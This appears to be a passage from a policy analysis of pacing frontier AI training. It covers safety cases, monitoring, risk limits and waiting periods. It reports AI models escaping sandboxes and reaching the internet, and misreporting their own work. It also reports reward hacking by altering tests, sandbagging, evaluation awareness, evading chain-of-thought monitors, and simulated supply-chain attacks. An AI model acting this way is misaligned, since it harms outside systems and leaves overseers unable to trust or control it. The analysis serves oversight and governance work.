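All of these measures have errors, and models keep improving between tests, so a sensible limit has to be below the level that regulators fear. As a rough example, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, that horizons double every four months, and that four months can pass between one test and the point when work stops after the next test. The horizon could double in that time, so the limit can be no higher than 80 hours. In METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the interval was about 3.5 times the central figure. Allowing for an error of that size lowers the limit to about 23 hours.

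That trigger would take effect about eleven months before a model reached 160 hours, and measurement error alone accounts for about seven of those months. Developers who want to train for longer therefore have a good reason to pay for better tests. The margin would not settle the argument about cheating, because GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the limit at 11.3 hours and over it at 71.

The calculation also assumes that someone knows at what point models become dangerous. Perplexity can be measured fairly exactly, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about what a given score means. A limit on the base model would also have to allow for any capabilities that RL adds later. Waiting for certainty also carries a political risk. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that its milestone has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

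### Gaming the measure

Companies normally want high scores, but a company near a limit that could stop its work would want low ones, and most benchmarks were not designed for that incentive. The company could divide a large training run into several smaller ones that each stay under a compute threshold. It could leave code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, which would worsen the pretrained model's perplexity on code without making the final model much weaker. It could also put little effort into finding the prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary haste.

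A company could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks examiners could probably detect this. They could train the model briefly on the tested tasks, because a hidden ability should return much faster than a missing one would develop. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. Private benchmarks would also help, because a company cannot easily prepare a model for questions it has never seen. But doing all this requires permission to train the model and read internal records, which is far more access than most outside testers get.

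A model might also underperform without anyone at the company intending it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, and Pachocki expects such awareness to increase. METR is concerned that further training could teach models to evade monitoring more successfully, which would make a clean result less reassuring. It says that a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

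## What evidence of safety would allow training to continue?

When a model reaches a threshold, most conditional schemes let its developer continue training only after showing that the next stage is safe enough. The usual way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. The main alternative is a numerical ceiling on risk, like the one the AI Futures Project suggested. Both methods require someone to decide how much doubt is tolerable, which nobody has yet settled for AI training.

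### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "During this six-week run, the model will not reach any computer outside the research cluster." This claim specifies an activity, a place and a period, while "This model is safe" is too vague. The developer then divides the claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence, such as test results or design records. The developer also explains why the evidence supports the claim and states the assumptions that must stay true. For example, a case that assumes the model has no internet access stops being valid as soon as someone connects the model to the internet.

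The argument linking evidence to a safety claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence without such an argument. Suppose a model fails 200 hacking tasks. This supports the claim only if the tasks resemble real attacks, the testers gave the model good tools, and the model performed as well as it could. Someone could dispute each of these assumptions, and writing them down shows a reviewer what to check.

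Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision to release a model. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and revise it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), did think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training and fine-tuning as development. But Feakins and colleagues find that researchers have said little about what the part of the case covering development would contain.

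A record of careful decisions provides weaker assurance for an AI model than for an aircraft engine. An engineer can usually explain why a part will hold, but an AI developer, who chooses the data and the rewards, cannot trace a model's behaviour back to those choices in the same way.

### A case for a run that has not finished

The developer has to predict what a training run will produce, whereas a release decision can draw on tests of the model itself. Before RL, the developer can examine the pretrained model, but the run is meant to change it. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller runs, earlier models, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the safeguards around the run.

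In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Inferring that a large run is safe from smaller ones is the weak step in this kind of safety case, because some behaviour may appear only in the large run. A developer can extrapolate less far by testing each checkpoint and renewing the safety case before training further, though each renewal takes time.

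Training and release also carry different dangers. After release, the developer has to worry about millions of users, some of them malicious. During training the model has no customers, and the main dangers are that it escapes, that it sabotages the work, or that somebody steals it. The developer also controls the model's surroundings during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during training, when alignment is less certain. As a model gains wider access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage and now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.

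The evidence may therefore be too weak to justify releasing a model but strong enough to justify training it further. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to put the same base model through further RL, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is reasonable if the faults came from the training Astra received after the base model was built, and if the containment is sound.

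### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to say what a safety case for training should contain. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL and leave out internal and external deployment. The technical part of the guidelines deals with alignment training, containment and monitoring.

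Alignment training should avoid teaching bad behaviour by accident. In RL a model may score well without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it becomes more common when training rewards it. OpenAI would have both people and AI agents inspect the training tasks, repair faulty ones and adjust the graders (the programs that score the model) to penalise exploits. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further work. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. If the model's score depended on how that reasoning looked, it could learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better.

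To contain its models, OpenAI would strengthen its sandboxes and the research systems that host them. Teams would repeatedly attack these defences using checkpoints from frontier runs, and would also attack every service the model could reach. The services matter because the July attack on Hugging Face began when models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server that stored copies of software packages, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI would also store records of its agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can rely on the records.

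The monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches most real violations, even if it also raises many false alarms. Suppose a run includes a million attempts at tasks, of which ten are real violations. If the monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand innocent attempts, investigators would have to sort nine real violations from about 1,000 false alarms. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. In August OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. When an alert suggested a serious security violation, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was false or pause the activity. Help Net Security put the extra computing power needed at about 20% of the computing power being monitored. Once somebody orders a stop, a newer system can cut off a research model's output within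 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the checks on the safety case itself. A colleague from outside the training team looks for holes in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. This last provision is important because a developer could otherwise get approval based on assumptions that turned out to be false in the second week and go on training for another two months.

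thezvi would welcome all of this but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about the habit of listing risks and dealing with each in turn, since the list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempt to do harm as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked escape is good news about containment and bad news about alignment, and a record that left it out would make the model look better than it is.

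### A case for an imagined run

Suppose a developer wants to use RL to train a new pretrained model on coding and research tasks for six weeks, in a cluster with no internet access. The developer's main claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the cluster. The table shows how the developer might support that claim. The details are invented, but most of the evidence is of the kinds OpenAI recommends.

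| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays within the range of ability for which the safeguards were designed | Forecasts from smaller runs; tests of each checkpoint | Dangerous abilities grow predictably with scale | A checkpoint does far better at hacking than the forecast |
| Training does not reward rule-breaking | Reviews of the tasks and of a sample of high-scoring attempts | The sample represents the whole dataset | Many high scores turn out to come from exploiting faulty tasks |
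| The model cannot reach outside computers | Repeated failure of strong models to break out | The new model is not much better at hacking than the models in those tests | Any unauthorised outside connection, even a harmless one |
| Staff would detect and stop a violation in time | Share of deliberately planted violations that the monitors catch; drills in stopping a run | The new model is as easy to monitor as the models in those tests | The monitors catch fewer planted violations on a new checkpoint, or staff discover an old violation that nobody noticed |
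| Good behaviour in tests carries over to the run itself | Similar behaviour in tests and in records of ordinary training | The model does not act differently when it recognises a test | The model behaves worse when it shows no sign of recognising a test |

Something close to one of these findings occurred on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, The Tribune reports. In the imagined case, this would disprove the claim about containment but support the claim about monitoring. If the developer had argued that either safeguard was enough, the case would be weaker but would still hold, and the run could continue. The run would have to stop, as OpenAI's did, if the developer had argued that it was safe only with both.

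Combining safeguards can easily make a safety case look stronger than it is. If containment fails in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one in ten planted violations, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in 1,000 per run only if the monitors catch real escapes as reliably as planted violations. A model able to find an unknown security flaw may also be harder to monitor. If the monitors missed half of the real escapes, the chance would be one in 200.

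Evidence from past incidents has a similar weakness. OpenAI ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July incident and found that the monitoring could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the system. The September alert is better evidence, because nobody had designed the monitoring around that escape.

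### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI's principles of 30 November would make the first capability threshold depend on monitorability, which is how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal to whoever is monitoring it. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is going to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. Spending more on monitoring may not help much if the model's reasoning reveals little.

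OpenAI has said that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which is one reason to require evidence that monitoring works. Its account of training suggests another. If a developer can't yet count on alignment during a run, it has to depend on containment and monitoring, and OpenAI concluded from the July incident that sandboxes alone are not enough.

Much of the other evidence in a safety case also depends on monitorability. In November OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

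- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Suppose Apollo found no subversion in tests or in internal use, but also found that the reasoning behind subversion would often be undetectable. The lack of findings would then be weak evidence of safety, because a subversive model might have produced the same results.

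A monitorable model could still be unsafe, because its developer might read its intentions perfectly and yet be too slow to stop it. A company that needed a good monitorability score might also be tempted to train its model to produce reassuring reasoning, so any such standard would have to include OpenAI's rule about graders. But a rule based on monitorability would reward developers for choosing safer designs. The AI Futures Project expects a good risk-based regime to discourage companies from training against the chain of thought and from letting models reason at length in ways that people cannot interpret.

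### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with these abilities needs strong evidence of good behaviour.

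Some of the evidence was very good. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. The company called Astra its most aligned model.

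If a tester runs 300 cases and sees no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a training run with a million attempts, 1% would be 10,000 violations. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

That assumption is doubtful for Astra. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognised it was being tested, in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at high effort. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can establish. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or it may behave the same way when it isn't, and the test score doesn't show which.

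The UK's AI Security Institute got less favourable results. It found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, tampering with software that other systems relied on. According to Forkast, Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories. This does not contradict the result of OpenAI's own test, but a safety case that cited only that test would be incomplete.

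Astra was also harder to monitor. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions did significantly worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. Monitors that saw only its actions did better than with Sol, according to Forkast. This is somewhat reassuring, but evidence from actions tends to come later than evidence from reasoning, and the delay could matter in a fast attack.

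The two findings are also more worrying together, because testers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test. If that reasoning becomes less revealing, the measured rate of evaluation awareness can fall while the real rate stays the same. The 41.1% figure may therefore be too low.

The reason Astra became harder to monitor is disputed. OpenAI used recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. The company attributes little or none of the decline to this technique, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up this kind of hidden computation could destroy chain-of-thought monitorability. The cause matters for pacing. If one design choice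 caused the decline, a monitorability threshold could push companies to give it up, but if models generally become harder to monitor as they become more capable, a strict threshold might stop progress for a long time.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI has not said what it means by "sufficient" monitorability in the principles it published the same month. The release may be consistent with those principles if the term means that monitors still catch most attempts, but it is hard to reconcile with them if the term means monitorability no worse than the previous model's.

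Outside testers have so far been able to conclude less than a regulator would want. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a test before release cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring, and the same is true for Astra. The November assessments may establish more, but they are limited too. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, which is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed. Transluce will review the quality of the alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company could cite a clean report from any of them in its safety case, but only as evidence for the specific claim the assessor tested.

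### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option would cap existential risk at about 1% per company per month. The independent assessors would use all this evidence to estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The estimates have to be made before any catastrophe, because nobody could learn from one that ended human control.

The 1% comes from a worked example. The group supposes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period at 75%, and supposes that regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It then spreads this 40% over three frontier companies.

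Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

or about 42%, so the arithmetic holds. A limit of 0.94% would give exactly 40%. The 75% for full speed corresponds to about 2.5% per company-month, which means that the limit asks companies to cut their monthly risk by somewhat more than half.

The total is sensitive to the number of companies and months:

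| Situation, with a limit of 1% | Separate monthly risks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 18 months | 54 | 42% |
| Three companies, 18 months, but one shared risk per month | 18 | 17% |
| Five companies, 18 months | 90 | 60% |
| Three companies, 30 months | 90 | 60% |

The last row shows a problem with the example. Its 18 months are how long the dangerous period would last at full speed, but pacing is meant to lengthen that period. The group thinks the United States could slow down by about a year before losing its lead. If that slowdown extended the period to 30 months and every company used its whole monthly allowance, the total risk would be 60%. To hold it at 40%, the regulator would have to lower each company's monthly limit to about 0.57%. A risk budget for the whole period would avoid this problem and also deal with new companies joining the frontier. The AI Futures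 Project notes that the risk would probably be lower early on and higher later, so a single monthly figure is also a simplification.

The limit of 1% per month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% per month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The group chose its figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone, so the figure is an estimate of what may be feasible, not evidence that a 40% chance of losing control of the future is acceptable. Someone who finds that chance unacceptable has a reason to prefer a ban or an international agreement, and the group also prefers an international agreement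 if one is possible.

The estimates would also be very hard to check against experience. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% per company-month would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which is more than eight years for three companies, and the risk would change with every new model during that time. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can at least draw on many hours of flight and on tests of individual parts.

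Assessors would first have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible. In a footnote to the 1% figure, the group acknowledges that this is hard to define. The threshold could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or when more than a billion people are dead. The earlier threshold is more useful because a government may have lost the power to intervene by the later one. But assessors using the earlier threshold would report a higher risk for the same company. In another footnote, the group notes that METR's existing report on risks at frontier companies contains no numerical risk estimates.

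### Burden and standard of proof

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, already objected that companies' safety policies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. The same objection could be made against a monthly risk limit. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's risk at 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%. The average is 1.3%, so the company must stop training. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.45% and it may continue. The choice of assessors would decide whether training continues, so companies would put pressure on them and on whoever appoints them.

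The AI Futures Project concedes most of this but argues that alternatives such as compute caps, though easier to verify, are only loosely related to the danger. Any rule that lets training continue accepts some level of risk, and an explicit estimate at least lets people argue about it. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker one for letting a small difference between two of them decide whether a company may train.

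A different weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms what its writers had already decided. They also reject other researchers' suggestion that testing can stop once a developer has produced a single compelling case, because engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of use.

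Feakins and colleagues are persuasive about what a good safety case looks like, but they don't explain in their reply why a company under commercial pressure would write one. OpenAI's dissenting report would help because someone would have the job of finding flaws, but that person would still work for the company. A reviewer who can obtain the raw evidence, not only the part the developer chose to include, seems a more reliable safeguard.

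Someone must also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Astra. Training continues until somebody shows that it is dangerous if the burden of proof is on the regulator, but waits if the burden is on the developer. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, accuses OpenAI of assuming that its RL must take place and then trying to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should have to guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems before it trains at all, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem.

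thezvi's answer depends on the size of the possible harm. If the damage is well within what OpenAI could pay, and OpenAI does pay, he would accept some expected interference. If the damage has no limit, he sees a very different situation. This suggests a standard of proof that rises with the stakes, so that a developer might need only reasonable evidence for a run whose worst outcome is a costly outage, and far stronger evidence where a failure could be irreversible. The difficulty is that the same run can belong in either group, depending on how capable one expects the model to become.

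Competition makes the standard even harder to set. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard rules, because the strength of a safety case is that its argument fits a particular system. OpenAI also wants standards that allow for different technical approaches, but it wants companies to apply them consistently and accepts that interpreting them will require some judgment. The more a regulator leaves to judgment, the more likely two honest reviewers are to reach different conclusions about similar runs at competing companies, so that one company has to stop while the other continues to train.

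## How long would developers wait, and what work could go on meanwhile?

Rules based on time or computing power require less of this judgment. Two honest reviewers with the same records should agree on whether a developer has waited 60 days. But these rules take little account of how safe a model is. A developer that wasted the wait may continue when it ends, unless somebody extends it.

| Rule | What starts it | What the developer may not do | Exemptions | Who may change it |
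|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial: 14 days | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | Use that model in research to make future models more capable | Safety, alignment and security research | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law: 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable frontier model finishes training | Use that model to make future frontier models more capable | Safety work | A qualified government agency |
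| AI Futures Project: nine months | Any model finishes training | Use that model to conduct or assist AI research | Ideally testing, monitoring and safety research | US government |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares | A government order, perhaps once AI can replace human software engineers | Spend less than 70% of compute on outside customers, or less than 25% on published safety research | Some details may stay unpublished | US government, guided by capability tests |

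### Anthropic's 14 days

Companies have used AI to improve AI for years. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei giving examples he considers mundane, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A rule that separated acceptable uses from dangerous ones would require measuring how much of the research the AI was doing, which is difficult. A waiting period avoids this by setting a date before which the newest model may not help build more capable models at all, and after which it may help as much as the company likes.

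According to Mynavi News, Anthropic can still use the new model for security and safety research during the 14-day wait, once it has established that the model is safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before it starts to influence its successor. Older models can still help with all research. The promise covers only Anthropic's own research, so as worded it would let the company sell the model from the first day. A customer could then use it for AI research before Anthropic's staff could.

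The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may add more days to the delay over time. Amodei justifies starting with so few by arguing that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

Häggström, a mathematician, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that Anthropic could lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, or less than three months. Six 60-day waits would add 360 days, and six 90-day waits would add 540. These figures are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the waits. He also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whatever its competitors do.

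This seems a fair estimate of the delay, but it leaves out the value of examining a model before it influences its successor. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests but short for an outside investigation. METR's study of the speed of progress at Anthropic took about eleven weeks, according to dates from the blog Tech Trenches. That study covered a whole company, so the comparison is loose, but an equally long investigation of a new model would fit into 90 days and not into 14.

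### The legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposed law would impose much the same restriction on every frontier developer, for longer. The main procedural difference is that an agency could extend the wait, whereas in the trial Anthropic makes that decision. If tests in the third week showed that a new model was inserting flaws into code, the agency could keep the model out of capability research until the developer had dealt with the problem.

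Lawmakers would have to define when a model has finished training. If every round of reinforcement learning restarted the 90-day wait, a company that trained its models continuously might never complete it. If only the first version counted, the company could start the wait with a weak version and improve it during the 90 days. A workable rule might restart the wait only when tests showed a large enough gain. The law would need to count the total gain since the last model that completed a wait, because otherwise a company could avoid a restart by making a series of small improvements.

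### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project would apply its rule to every model, so nobody would have to decide which ones were significantly better. Auditors would instead have to judge whether a model was conducting or assisting AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do with some practice. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. A more complicated version of the rule would limit the capability of models used in research, whatever their age.

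Under a nine-month rule, companies would probably release a model publicly before using it in their own AI research. Today they often do the reverse. The AI Futures Project thinks the change would help society respond, because outsiders would have months to discover what a model could do before it began helping to build its successors. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its goals.

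People who doubt that RSI will be fast have less reason to object to this rule than to most others. The gap between a nine-month-old model and the newest is large if models improve quickly, but if they improve slowly, the older model is nearly as good and the company loses little.

### Illustration: a new model every 120 days

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier-advancing model every 120 days, and each model has to wait. The table shows how long the developer can use each model in capability research before the next one finishes training. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of generations per year in which each model helps build the next. This limit is calculated as if building a model took no time once the wait is over, so the real number would be lower.

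| Wait | Days of use before the next model is finished | Share of the 120 days | Most generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100% | No limit |
| 14 days | 106 | 88% | 26 |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 | 25% | 4 |
| Nine months (about 270 days) | 0 | 0% | About 1.4 |

The developer's researchers can still use earlier models while a new one waits. Under a 90-day wait, they use the previous model for 90 days, then the new one for 30 days before its successor is ready. They keep using it for another 90 days while the successor waits. Each model is therefore still the best one available to them for 120 days, but that period starts 90 days later than it would without the wait. Under the nine-month rule, the best permitted model is always two or three generations behind the newest.

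A fixed wait takes up more of the development cycle as development speeds up, which is useful in a rule meant to stop runaway self-improvement. If the developer finished a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would leave no time to use each model before the next one was finished, and a 14-day wait would leave 46 days. But a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so it would barely limit the pace. At today's pace, even the 60- and 90-day waits would slow a company only modestly, and they would matter mainly if AI shortened the cycle.

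### Compute shares

The AI Futures Project's other approach limits how much computing power a company can use to make its models more capable. Under the suggested shares, a company with 100,000 chips would use at least 70,000 to run models for outside customers and 25,000 for safety research that it publishes. It could instead donate some of those 25,000 to nonprofits working on AI safety. At most 5,000 chips would be left for capability research, including training. The company would keep most of its revenue, because that comes from serving customers.

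The company might try to have its customers do research for it. For example, another firm could pay to run the company's models, use them to produce training data and sell the data back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or on records of the work they do for customers. With harsh enough penalties, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce the shares, though the group would prefer auditors with extensive access.

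IFP, a think tank, proposes encouraging companies to redirect resources only after their research crosses a risk threshold. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed it would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes models safer or society more resilient. Fixed shares, by contrast, would apply from the date of the order. But IFP's proposal depends on a good threshold for risky research, and nobody has yet supplied one.

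A large cut in compute may also slow progress less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute. If each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, a company that cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% would end up one step behind where it would have been. ChinaTalk makes the general point to reassure people who fear that the United States would lose its lead. It is less welcome to people who want more time, because a 90% cut might gain only as much time as one step normally takes.

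### What the AI Futures Project's model projects

The AI Futures Project tested both approaches on its own model of AI progress, using the median assumptions of two of its members. In the run with compute shares, the limits start when companies fully automate software engineering. The remaining 5% of compute goes to capability research, and the project assumes that the published safety research produces as much capability progress as another 5% would. The effective share is therefore 10%, the same as if companies had to spend 90% of their compute on customers.

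The projected effects differ mainly in when the slowdown happens:

- With compute shares, most of the extra time comes while models are still at relatively low levels of capability.
- With the nine-month rule, progress is faster than under compute shares at lower levels and slower at higher ones.
- Introducing compute shares earlier delays the automation of software engineering, but adds less time to the period after it.

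The nine-month rule has the better timing by the group's own reasoning, because the group most wants extra time late in the process, when moving too fast is most dangerous and the AIs are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. Still, the group thinks a well-run system of risk assessments would do better than either option.

These projections all come from one group's model and depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the most disputed questions in the field. The direction of the results is easier to believe than any particular number of months, because a rule that restricts AI assistance should matter more as that assistance becomes more important.

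### Where safety research ends

Three of the four rules let a developer do something in the name of safety that it could not otherwise do, and the nine-month rule would ideally do the same. This gives companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research, and the description would often be accurate. For example, a method that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests is alignment work, but it also produces a better coding model. The AI Futures Project expects that most research would mix safety and capabilities work, and that a regulator, who knows less than the company, would find it very hard to separate them.

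Its solution for compute shares is to have companies publish, by default, the results and code of everything they run on the safety share. A company could still use that share for capability research, but it would pay for all the computing power while its competitors got the benefits for free. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and would seldom have to decide what kind of research it was.

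Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company would not want to publish the design of its best model, so it might study an older or simpler one, and the findings might not apply to the best one. The group would approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for others. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any capability gains. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities research instead, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

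Publishing a capability improvement stops one company from gaining an advantage, but it also lets every company move faster, including any that the rule does not cover. For this reason, the group asks for publication only of safety research under a domestic rule. Its plan for an international agreement would make all AI research public. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

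The AI Futures Project considers another arrangement about as good as publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would confirm its purpose and estimate the value of any capability insights. If the insights were worth a lot, the regulator would adjust the required safety share. This would allow more realistic experiments, but auditors and the regulator would have to make many of the judgments that publication avoids.

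The exemption for safety research creates a different problem for waiting periods, because it covers work on aligning the next model, where a misaligned model could do the most damage. Suppose a new model subtly favours training methods that preserve its own goals. A 90-day ban on capability research would not stop it from recommending those methods if the company assigned it to alignment research on the first day. Anthropic's condition that the model must first be safe for internal use helps only to the extent that tests can detect this behaviour. Under a narrower exemption, staff could study the new model and use it to find security flaws, but only people and older models could design its successor's alignment training until the wait was over.

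### What supporters would do with the time

Amodei wrote in September that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thinks pacing would help with operational excellence, alignment, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and would allow more time for testing and evaluation. He also wants the public to have time to discuss how society should use the technology.

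The AI Futures Project would add a rapid effort to improve security, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. It would also use capable AIs for safety research and for improving institutions. Its international plan aims for roughly a decade of slower, more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The decade would provide time to solve alignment, share AI's benefits and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power. Axios adds that a slower timeline could also make massive job losses less severe.

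Only some of these uses fit into a short wait. A company can fix security flaws in weeks, and Anthropic says that delaying its next pretraining run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Researchers may need years to learn how to read a model's goals from its internal workings, and legislatures rarely act within 90 days. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, and 90-day waits could add up to that only over several generations of models, if at all.

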